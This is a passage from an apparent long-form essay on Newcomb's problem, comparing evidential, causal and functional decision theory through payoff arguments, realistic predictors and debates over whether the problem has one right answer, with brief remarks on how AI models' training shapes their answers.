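| Imitation | Only models trained on Claude's output show the trend | Models with no such training show it equally |
| Multi-agent training | Attitudes shift during that stage of training | Attitudes are already in place before it |

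The first test would be the most informative about the skill view but the hardest to run, because arguments about Newcomb's problem appear in textbooks, forums and discussions of game theory. Researchers would have to remove them without removing what a model needs to reason well about probability and choice. They would also need new problems that the model could not recognise, including some with payoffs, like the $1,001 prize, that make the familiar answer wrong according to every theory.

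## Whether payoffs can settle the dispute

Kimi K2.6 moved towards CDT because of how the researchers scored its answers, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is partly about how to score answers. A skill normally has a test that everyone accepts, so a chess player who keeps losing can't claim to be the stronger player. One-boxers offer their winnings as such a test, but two-boxers don't accept it.

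### Two ways to score the same people

Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right about 90% of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 90 people get $1,000 each | $101,000 |

Overall, one-boxers average almost nine times as much as two-boxers. But among people whose opaque box has the same contents, every two-boxer gets $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Half of the 200 opaque boxes hold the million. If each group had faced equal numbers of full and empty boxes, one-boxers would have averaged $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

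Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital that admits the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its rival and still do better with patients who are equally ill. Because the hospital did not make its patients ill, a fair comparison matches them by how ill they were when they arrived. Two-boxers likewise want to compare people whose boxes had the same contents, because choosing does not change what is in the box. A one-boxer can reply that a patient learns nothing about how ill she is from her choice of hospital, whereas someone who takes one box learns that the million is probably there.

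Each theory therefore supports the comparison that makes its advice look best. The two averages are EDT's values for the two acts, and the constant $1,000 is two-boxing's advantage under CDT. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that anyone who defines the rational choice as the one with the higher average has already assumed EDT. Likewise, anyone who insists on matching people by what is in the box has already assumed most of CDT.

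### Why repeated play settled the Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem also divided intelligent people who were sure of their answers. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with no car behind it and then lets the contestant switch. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. Classroom trials and computer simulations then changed many minds. In 300 games, someone who always switches should win about 200 cars and someone who never switches about 100.

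The count of cars was convincing because the car's position does not depend on whether the contestant tends to switch, so switchers and non-switchers face the same mix of games. If the producers had predicted who would switch and placed the cars accordingly, the losers could have said that the winners were given easier games.

In an example from Wells, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Everyone agrees that the people who paid are poorer because they chose badly.

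Repeated play would not have the same effect in Newcomb's problem. A thousand rounds would only confirm the averages that both sides already expect.

### Lewis's reply and the standoff

The one-boxers' argument has come to be named after their taunt, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, to avoid implying that the choice caused the reward.

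Lewis then asked whether one-boxers should at least accept the principle behind his reply, which is that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich. He tried to construct a case that would put them in the two-boxers' position. Suppose the predictor changes sides and fills the box only if he predicts the choice that EDT considers irrational. There are three possibilities:

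- If EDT considers one-boxing irrational, the predictor rewards one-boxers. Taking one box is then evidence of the million, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT considers two-boxing irrational, the predictor rewards two-boxers, and EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million, and EDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000.

All three are contradictory, so no predictor could carry out this policy. Once someone who follows EDT learns that the predictor richly rewards an act, EDT recommends that act. A two-boxer can know in advance that his choice will probably leave him poorer than people who choose otherwise, but no such reward can put a one-boxer in that position. Lewis still favored taking both boxes, but he concluded, with regret, that the dispute was a standoff, because two-boxers could consistently say that being poorer proved nothing and one-boxers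 could consistently disagree.

### What a fair comparison would require

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reports Joyce's reply that CDT makes the best of the situation the chooser is in, while EDT does not. Schwarz also accepts that most one-boxers end up with a million but still considers their choice irrational.

Wells supports this position with a case he calls Bluecomb. Instead of predicting your choice, an observer looks at your eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they are blue. Blue-eyed people who take one box become much richer than green-eyed people who take both, but they still give up $1,000 by leaving the other box. They owe their wealth to their eye color, and Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem likewise owe theirs to whatever feature of their brains the predictor detected.

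Evidentialists can accept what Wells says about Bluecomb. You know your eye colour before you choose, so your choice gives you no evidence about it, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. But in Newcomb's problem you don't know what the predictor found in your brain, and your choice is excellent evidence about it. Bluecomb therefore shows that wealth isn't always a sign of good choices, but one-boxers' wealth could still be a sign that they chose well.

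The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose argument Spencer discusses, agrees that a fair comparison must give everyone equal opportunities. Causal theorists hold that a two-boxer with an empty box had no opportunity to get the million, since neither choice would have given it to him. Ahmed instead counts something as an opportunity if your confidence that you will get it depends on what you intend to do. By that standard, all choosers have the same opportunities, and one-boxers do better with them. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich.

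Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both, in which neither persuades the other. Chloe distinguishes the money people are given from the money their choices add. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers have an average of $901,000 in front of them and leave $1,000 of it behind, while two-boxers have an average of $101,000 and take it all. She compares one-boxers to an heir whose fortune is poor evidence that he invests wisely. Erica thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the $1,000 was evidence that the million was there.

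### Two foolish professors

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) uses a short play to make both theories look ridiculous. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets, although it hurts every time. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it shocks him either way, but slightly worse if he doesn't touch it. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant melody if he touches it and does nothing otherwise. Touching the outlet is better in either case, so CDT recommends it. But nobody has ever heard the melody, while children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

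Professor Evidentia wants to shock a visitor with a stun gun, for the visitor's own good. The previous week, a reliable machine predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and gave the visitor 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Shocking the visitor now is therefore evidence that the visitor will have had only one shock in all, while not shocking her is evidence that she has already had 20. The visitor remembers what happened and begs Evidentia to stop. Evidentia accepts that she would have no reason to shock the visitor if she knew what the visitor knows, so she puts her fingers in her ears to avoid finding out.

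Most readers side with EDT in the first scene and with CDT in the second, although the two choices have the same structure. Almost no decision theorist holds a theory on which both professors choose wrongly. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory must not only give an attractive account of their own but also explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. One possible explanation, which he draws partly from the philosopher Adam Bales, is that readers may suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the predicting machine is only a smoke detector. If the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, both CDT and EDT would recommend that they stop.

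Experience may also fail to teach people the right answer, because what a learner picks up from feedback depends on which cases are compared. A cat that has touched an outlet avoids outlets afterwards, as EDT recommends, because it compares occasions when it touched one with occasions when it didn't. Kimi learned the opposite lesson because its training compared different answers given to the same opponents.

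### Paying for a box that is probably empty

Two-boxers can say they never had a chance at the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which causal theorists lose money they could have kept by declining an offer. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and you can buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

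If you buy a box, it has a 25% chance of containing the $3:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT uses your credences before you take account of your own choice. The seller left at most one box empty, so whatever you believe about her prediction, you must think that at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of being full. That box seems to be worth buying:

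0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

Once a causal theorist has paid, he too expects to have lost money. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to construct a case in which he is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

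Causal theorists could answer that nobody can predict them well enough, but the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put in $2.25 instead of $3. Buyers then lose $0.10 on average, while one of the boxes still has an expected value of at least $1.125 under CDT. A buyer can defeat the original scheme by tossing a coin to choose a box, but a seller who sees him do it can empty both boxes. Causal theorists could also dismiss the case as too artificial to matter, but CDT is best known for its answer to Newcomb's problem, which is also artificial.

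A third answer is that a theory may reasonably give different advice at different times, as CDT does before and after the prediction and EDT does before and after someone sees into the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that an event explains the change in each of these cases, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. In the first case the chooser loses causal influence over the boxes' contents, and in the second the chooser learns what they are.

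The most promising response is to revise CDT. A causal theorist could adopt a range of credences instead of a single one and judge each option by its worst expected result within that range. They would then decline both of the seller's boxes and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement doesn't help, because none of the three options still looks best once you have settled on it.

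This revision shows that the case Oesterheld and Conitzer call a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT is not a counterexample to two-boxing. Two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains, whereas buying a particular box from the seller is better than refusing only if that box contains money. Matching people by what is in the boxes also defends the buyers less well than it defends two-boxers. Suppose 100 people each buy a box, and the seller's only mistakes are predicting that a buyer would choose the other box. If 75 lose $1 and 25 gain $2, they would have done better on average by refusing the same boxes. Their remaining defence is that people who do refuse usually leave two full boxes behind.

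### Other losses for causal theorists

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published several counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, Paul can press a button that would kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Paul thinks he probably isn't one, and pressing the button can't make him one, so CDT recommends pressing it.

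Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death is worth −100, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. CDT values pressing the button at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, compared with zero for leaving it alone. But if 95% of people who would press it are psychopaths, pressing is strong evidence that Paul is one. EDT therefore values pressing at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100, or −94.5, and recommends leaving the button alone. Many people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem find that answer hard to reject.

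Spencer describes a related case, Frustrating Boxes, in which the players' winnings can be compared. You may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. One of the boxes contains $100. The predictor put the money in B if it expected you to take A, and in A if it expected you to take B. If it expected you to take the envelope, it tossed a coin to choose the box. A causal theorist who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50 and rejects the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about which box people will take, those who take a box average $10, while those who take the envelope always get $40.

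Everyone in this game has $40 in the envelope and $100 in one of the boxes, so nobody can blame a poor result on a lack of opportunity. Spencer thinks opportunities are equal on both Ahmed's definition and the causal theorist's. Joyce has argued that CDT never gives bad advice to someone whose beliefs have reached an equilibrium during deliberation. But Spencer points out that someone who thinks they are 50% likely to take each box is in such an equilibrium, and that CDT then rules out only the envelope.

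A causal theorist can still accept the losses. In a similar game that Gallow describes, Chloe's final theory requires her to take an envelope that pays $10 on average instead of one that always pays $20. She reasons that people who take the $20 usually pass up $100 in the other envelope. Her position is consistent, but she can no longer say that her rivals are richer only because the predictor gave them more.

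### A loss for evidential theorists

Some of EDT's advice looks just as strange. Suppose someone who follows EDT can either look inside the opaque box before she chooses or pay a fee to choose without looking. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, and that the predictor will probably have foreseen this. Wells calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. However, this can't support a payoff argument for CDT, because for any smaller fee she still ends up richer on average than someone who follows CDT.

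Wells therefore adds a predictor to his game with the fair coin. You can again take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and it contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. After the coin toss, the predictor forecast whether you would pay for the box and set a light:

- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected you to take it for free.
- The light is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected you to pay.
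- In the other two cases, a second coin toss determined whether the light is on.

Looking at the light is free, but choosing without looking costs $2,000. Suppose the predictor is perfect and you see that the light is on. If you pay for the box, it must hold the cheque, and you end up with $3,000. If you take it for free, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds, and your expected gain is $2,667. If the light is off, you have an expected loss of $3,667 if you pay and a certain loss of $4,000 if you don't. EDT therefore recommends paying $3,000 for a box you could take for free, whether the light is on or off.

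An evidential theorist can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while a causal theorist gains $1,000. Everyone had the same chance of the cheque, and Wells concludes that the evidential theorist is poorer because she chose badly.

An evidentialist might blame her inability to commit in advance, since EDT would recommend committing to look and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't commit either and still does better. This is a good reply, but the causal theorist who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday is in much the same position as the evidentialist, since both pay to stop themselves from following their own theory later.

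### Ranking theories by their success

Preston Greene, one of the researchers who tested the game-show version of Newcomb's problem, has proposed a success-first approach. As Spencer explains it, theorists should find out which decision theories best bring about what ultimately matters under certain idealised conditions. If they apply this test to people's dispositions to choose, one-boxing wins, even when both boxes are transparent, a result supporters of FDT would welcome. But a causal theorist who applies the test to individual acts, with the contents of the box held fixed, will find that two-boxing wins. The ranking depends on whether theorists evaluate dispositions or acts, which is already part of the dispute.

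The choice of test problems matters too. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any theory will do worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people simply for following the rival. For example, CDT would do better than its rivals if a millionaire paid only causal theorists. To rank the theories overall, someone has to decide how much each problem counts, perhaps by how often it occurs. Newcomb's problem would then hardly count, since almost nobody faces it. An Adversarial Offer might count for more, because people have a motive to set one up if they can profit from it.

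In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) object more generally to a claim they had often heard from people in AI safety, that one can choose between decision theories by picking the one that gets the most utility. They argue that any precise definition of winning either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or depends on a further assumption that needs its own defence. For example, a rule against strategies that are certain to do worse than an alternative is reasonable, but many incompatible strategies satisfy it. One commenter on *Winning isn't enough* explains that defining winning precisely enough to rank decision theories already requires choosing a decision theory. Another defends winning as a criterion by arguing that a choice can determine whether the situation in which you make it ever arises, but someone who accepts that argument already thinks much as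 FDT's supporters do.

Performance is better evidence when the different ways of scoring it agree. It settled the Monty Hall problem, and an engineer who builds an agent before the prediction is made can use the one-boxers' average payoff whichever theory he accepts. Standard CDT's losses in Frustrating Boxes are serious evidence against it, as are standard EDT's losses in Wells's game with the light, because unequal opportunities don't explain the losses in either case. A theorist who revises a theory in response to such losses may well be exercising a skill.

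However, correcting these losses doesn't resolve the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. The version of CDT that uses a range of credences recommends refusing the seller's boxes, taking the envelope in Frustrating Boxes and not paying for anything in Wells's game. FDT appears to recommend the same choices, since in each game it favours the policy with the best average result. If so, two people who followed these theories would earn the same amount in all three games, but the CDT follower would still take both of Newcomb's boxes and the FDT follower would take only one.

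## Whether the problem is misunderstood or underspecified

Experts might disagree about Newcomb's problem because they picture different situations. The usual story leaves out how the predictor works, and people who assume different methods could each be right about the case they have in mind. Neal gives the most detailed defence of this explanation. He argues that CDT gives the right answer once the predictor's method is clear, which is to take both boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one box if it simulates the chooser.

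### A predictor that could exist

The statistical predictor uses only the rates at which different kinds of people take one box. In one of Neal's numerical examples, 800 people in every 1,000 belong to group A, and 40 of them would take one box. The other 200 belong to group B, and 110 of them would. If the predictor forecast each group's majority choice, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group B and for a random 14% of group A. It then correctly predicts 77% of each.

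The predictor can't find these rates by asking people what they would do, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal's solution requires deception but no new technology. The predictor stages the game for a sample of people and bribes others to pose as past players who vouch for its accuracy. It then checks whether the sample's choices would have allowed the claimed accuracy. If not, it claims a different accuracy to new people, and repeats this until the claim is true. From then on, it can tell players the truth.

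Your choice is evidence about the money because it is evidence about your group. Before you choose, your chance of being in group B is 20%. It rises to 73% (110 in 150) if you take one box and falls to 11% (90 in 850) if you take both. The chance of the million is therefore 77% if you take one box and 23% if you take both, so EDT values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

This works only if you don't know your group. If you knew that you were in group B, and knew the predictor's rule, you would be sure of the million whatever you did, and even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The predictor could keep people from knowing their group by basing the groups on brain volume or gene variants.

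Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) overlook this requirement in *The philosopher's paradox*, which tells a story meant to support one-boxing. An oracle asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and wins just $1,000. But her classmates had recently scoffed at another contestant for taking one box, so, as Neal points out, she could have worked out beforehand that her opaque box was empty. She would have won nothing by taking only that box.

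Private knowledge can also weaken the evidence. A player who thinks of an unusual argument while deliberating may doubt that statistics about other people apply to him. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but someone who knows that he has a trait shared by only a fifth of the population should be only 56% confident that the prediction about him is right. That is still well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour taking one box.

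### From the smoking lesion to the boxes

Neal tries to lead one-boxers to his answer through a series of similar cases, starting with the smoking lesion problem, in which nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke. Evidentialists can agree by using the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, you learn that you probably have the lesion when you notice the craving, and you learn nothing more by smoking.

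In Neal's next case, the lesion affects how people reason. Everyone craves cigarettes and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. Craving cigarettes therefore doesn't show whether someone has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Neal thinks you should still smoke. Ahmed, whom he quotes, considers the case absurd, because a realistic lesion would also have to make people smoke when they had never heard of its link with cancer.

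The third case is an impersonal Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills everybody's box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. You know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. If you consider yourself typical, taking one box should make you 80% confident that most people do the same and that your box contains the million, so EDT recommends it. But in any population, two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't defend their choice by arguing that it makes them richer.

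A one-boxer could answer by comparing people across towns. Suppose one town has 80 one-boxers and 20 two-boxers, and every opaque box there contains $1,000,000. Another has 20 one-boxers and 80 two-boxers, and every opaque box there is empty. Over both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The dispute over whether to compare people within a town or across towns is the same as the dispute over whether to compare only people whose boxes have the same contents.

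Neal's last case returns to individual predictions. A town's Norwegian and Italian settlers differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80% of the townspeople, perhaps because it has seen church registers, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew what linked your choice to the prediction, you would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the link is, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know it. He suspects that people miss this because the town has too many possible links to imagine, whereas a lesion is either present or absent.

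Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Your choice stops being a sign of what is in the box once you learn what links it to the prediction, so he sees nothing wrong with choosing differently after that. He thinks that assuming this change doesn't matter means assuming that EDT is wrong.

Neal replies that EDT would then seem to recommend paying to find out whether you have the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer is. This seems to be a mistake about EDT. In the example with two groups, suppose someone gets an unexpected chance to learn his group after the prediction, and accepting it is no evidence of which group he is in. He knows that once he learns his group, he will take both boxes. His chance of the million is 31%, so EDT values learning his group at about $312,000, compared with $770,000 for taking one box without learning it. EDT therefore recommends refusing the information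 even when it is free. That is also strange, but Wells had already described the same aversion to looking.

The concrete details rule out magic and backward causation. But the argument still depends on the claim that if a choice is best whatever the link is, it is also best when you don't know the link. Evidentialists reject that claim in the abstract problem too.

### A predictor that simulates you

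Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although EDT would then value taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may therefore come from imagining a predictor that almost never fails. Neal argues that statistics could not make a predictor that accurate, because a person's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and the room in detail.

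If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, as functionalists believe, the simulation is conscious too. It would have the same thoughts as you and could not tell that it was a simulation, so you can't be sure that you are the real person. There are two possibilities:

- If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000.
- If you are the simulation, "taking" one box makes the predictor put $1 million in the real person's box.

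With an equal chance of each, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is:

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box. This requires no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the real box. Any chance above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough.

The calculation assumes that a simulation would care about the real person's money. A selfish simulation that expected to be switched off whatever it chose would have nothing to gain, so under CDT a selfish chooser should act as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for someone who is never sure whether she is the real person or the simulation to be so indifferent to the real person's money. He also doubts that anyone could simulate every human closely enough, partly because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A program on an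 ordinary computer would be easy to copy, but he regards its choice as a different problem.

Someone might object that a chooser who may be a simulation doesn't know the set-up, so this isn't Newcomb's problem. Neal is willing to accept that, but would then conclude that a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. In either case, the intuition that one should take one box when the predictor almost never fails would not favour EDT over CDT.

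*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility makes a difference, and attributes this belief to a well-documented cognitive illusion. Neal's argument can withstand this criticism because his answer depends on the predictor's method, not its accuracy.

### A small credence in causal influence

One-boxers might also be picturing a situation in which their choice affects the money. As Ninan's suggestion implies, even a slight suspicion of this can make CDT recommend one box. The threshold is about 0.1% if the influence would settle the contents completely, but that assumption doesn't fit a predictor who often makes mistakes. With one who is right 80% of the time, the most that your choice could plausibly do is raise the chance of the million from 20% to 80%. If c is your credence that it does so, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT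 is:

c × 0.6 × $1,000,000 − $1,000

CDT then favours one box when c is above 1 in 600, or about 0.17%.

A long record of success can push even a sceptic past the threshold. Suppose you consider only two explanations, an ordinary predictor who is right 90% of the time and an influence that makes the predictor always right. The ordinary predictor would get 100 forecasts in a row right about once in 38,000 attempts. After seeing such a run, someone who began with a credence of 1 in 37 million in the influence should raise it to just over 0.1%. Other explanations, such as a more accurate predictor or a hidden trick, would also gain credence, so the actual increase would be smaller. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) quotes the philosopher McKay, who made a similar point that an extraordinary record "undermines your belief that your choice can have no causal influence". She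 also thought you might come to suspect clever cheating.

Neal excludes such doubts by requiring choosers to ignore the possibility that they are wrong about the set-up. People can accept that rule for the sake of argument while the suspicion still affects their intuitions, so Ninan's suggestion may explain why one-boxing appeals even to some people who know the rules.

It is less convincing as an account of philosophers who explicitly set causal influence aside. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who is certain to do whatever he does. Leslie can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He grants that this isn't true causation but calls it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". His reasoning would be the same if his credence in ordinary influence were zero.

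### Whether you have already decided

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal theorists should take one box even without any such suspicion. According to Neal, Spohn thinks your decision comes before the prediction even if you first consider the question afterwards, because considering it only reveals a view you already held. If so, the decision can causally influence the prediction, and CDT must count the million among the decision's effects. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion.

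Viger and colleagues consider Spohn's reasoning the closest to their own. They hold that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, so her psychology determines both what she will choose and what the predictor sees. They compare a decision to a golf swing, in which the follow-through happens after the ball has gone. A golfer with a sore shoulder might decide to skip the follow-through because the shot will already have gone well or badly by then, but if she does this, she will keep hitting bad shots.

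The analogy explains how a later act can be part of the same process as an earlier success. But the golfer plays badly because she is already planning to stop when she starts her swing, and that plan spoils the first half of it. A person who had never thought about Newcomb's problem before the interview had no such plan. Causal theorists can agree that it would have been good to be disposed, during the interview, to take one box, and still ask what that person should do now.

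### Claims that the problem makes no sense

Other writers deny that the situation is coherent. In *Against Newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) quotes Mackie's claim that it "simply cannot occur" and advises anyone who believes they are in it to think again. José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher Neal quotes, challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain how a rational chooser could have the beliefs it requires. The predictor with two groups seems to meet this challenge. Mackie may be partly right about nearly perfect predictors, since Neal himself thinks they would need a simulation that arguably breaks the usual rules.

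Requiring the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers deals with Levi's complaint, but Wolpert and Benford argue that the story can still mean either that the predictor has a fixed accuracy given your choice or that the choice and the prediction are statistically independent. Neal answers that independence would leave the predictor with no skill. Independence would also remove the conflict between EDT and CDT, because both would recommend taking both boxes. With a fixed accuracy, they still disagree.

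Slezak thinks the problem has no right answer, and that attempts to make it realistic miss the source of the puzzle. In his view, the story requires a link between choice and prediction that no causal account can explain. Like Jeffrey in his late work, he compares the problem to Escher's staircase, which seems to climb for ever but arrives back where it began. To decide what to do, you have to consider what the predictor expects, but that depends on the decision you are trying to make. Slezak therefore sees the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma against yourself, in which the predictor makes your own decision look like another player's.

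Slezak's account might explain why thinking about the boxes can feel circular, but it doesn't show that the problem is contradictory. The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", can't consistently be true or false, but Newcomb's problem has two consistent outcomes. You can take one box and find the million, or take both and find the opaque box empty. The circularity also disappears if the prediction is based on statistics that don't take your deliberation into account. Neal and Slezak both think that philosophers have misunderstood the problem, but Neal wants a more realistic story, while Slezak wants philosophers to stop looking for one.

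### How much of the disagreement this could explain

The different ways of filling in the story lead to these recommendations:

| What the chooser believes | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor uses statistics, and I don't know my group | One box | Both boxes |
| The predictor uses statistics, and I know my group and its rule | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| I am as likely to be a simulation as the real person, and I care about the real person's money | One box | One box |
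| The predictor is very accurate, and there is at least a 0.2% chance that my choice settles what is in the box | One box | One box |
| The prediction is unrelated to my choice | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Only people who accept the first description have to choose between EDT and CDT. Two people with different descriptions in mind could give opposite answers without disagreeing about rational choice.

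This probably happens often among people new to the problem, since small changes to the story reversed the majority's choice in experiments by Greene and his colleagues. It could also explain part of the gap between philosophers and LessWrong writers, many of whom imagine a predictor that runs an accurate model of the chooser. But supporters of FDT also recommend cooperating with an identical copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players are real and care only about their own winnings, so the chance of being a simulation can't explain that advice.

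Specialists are less likely to be confused about the rules. Neal says that Ahmed, Gallow and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius all describe a predictor who is right 90% of the time, which doesn't require a simulation. Viger and colleagues use a more accurate predictor. Like Neal, they assume that an ordinary common cause explains its success, yet they take one box and he takes both.

If specialists thought the question lacked crucial details, we would expect many to have declined to answer it. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 30% of all respondents who knew the problem favoured neither answer, compared with about 6% of the 48 specialists. But some specialists may have filled in missing details from the standard version without noticing they were missing.

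Clearing up misunderstandings would not always favour two-boxing either. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, first assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. Under that assumption, as in Levi's example, even EDT recommends taking both boxes. A two-boxer who started from it might switch to one box on learning that the predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

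A survey could measure the effect by asking specialists the standard question and then asking about Neal's two groups, with causal influence explicitly ruled out. In 2020, 35 of the 45 specialists who took a side chose both boxes. If half of the 10 one-boxers had misread the problem and switched, the two-box share would rise from 78% to 89%. Even half seems too high an estimate, because Ahmed, like Viger and colleagues, had defended one-boxing in print while already accepting most of the conditions that Neal adds.

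## Whether there is a single right answer

Neal and Ahmed can agree about how the predictor works and still give opposite answers. One of them may be making a mistake. But there may be no facts about which choices are rational, or the word "rational" may be too imprecise for this case to have a single right answer. Philosophers have tried to combine the two theories, and only some of their proposals assume that a right answer exists.

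### Realism and anti-realism

*Realism and Rationality*, a LessWrong post, defines realism as the view that there are some things people should do or think, and anti-realism as the view that there are no such things. If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. Some LessWrong writers call themselves anti-realists but argue that CDT is incorrect and FDT is better. The post compares them to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

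Supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how each kind of chooser will behave, how much money each will win and what each choice is evidence for, but they disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice. An anti-realist doubts that anything in the world could make one answer correct. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that once people have said exactly what they want from a decision theory, they have nothing left to debate.

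Realists reply that this turns real disagreements into trivial ones. *Realism and Rationality* gives an example based on one of Parfit's arguments. A dying man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion equally intense years of pleasure, plus a lollipop. One theorist says he should accept, because the lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive. Another says he should refuse, because he will almost certainly suffer for nothing. If "should" meant "would maximise expected value", the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second would be contradicting himself. Likewise, if "rational" meant "has the highest news value", two-boxers would only be misusing a word.

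Parfit's argument is good evidence that people who argue about Newcomb's problem are trying to state facts, but weaker evidence that those facts exist. *Realism and Rationality* concedes that the philosopher Sharon Street has a serious objection to realism. She points out that natural selection did not favour accurate intuitions about what we should do, so if there are facts about this, our intuitions would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. The post is still sympathetic to realism, partly because people who deliberate usually assume that some answers are better than others.

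A reader's comment on the post suggests a way to keep talking about what people should do without assuming that "should" has one exact meaning. Physicists still say that two events happened at the same time, even though relativity rules out absolute simultaneity, because they mean something like "at about the same time, for people on Earth". Similarly, "rational" may work well in ordinary cases but have no definite application in Newcomb's problem.

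### Treating "rational" as an imprecise word

Adam Bales defends a view of this kind in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018). He argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that EDT and CDT each correspond to one way of making it precise, which philosophers call a sharpening. A paint sample on the border between red and orange is red on some reasonable sharpenings of "red" but not on others, so there is no fact about whether it is red. Similarly, taking one box is permissible on the evidential sharpening but impermissible on the causal one. A student who refuses to study for an exam is irrational on both, so he is definitely irrational.

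The person in front of the boxes still has to choose. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) considered how to act when permissibility is indeterminate, though he did not discuss Newcomb's problem. He argued that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good under every way of resolving the indeterminacy and better under at least one.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes two variants of Newcomb's problem that show what this rule would require. In both, the predictor is right 99% of the time and the opaque box may hold $1 million.

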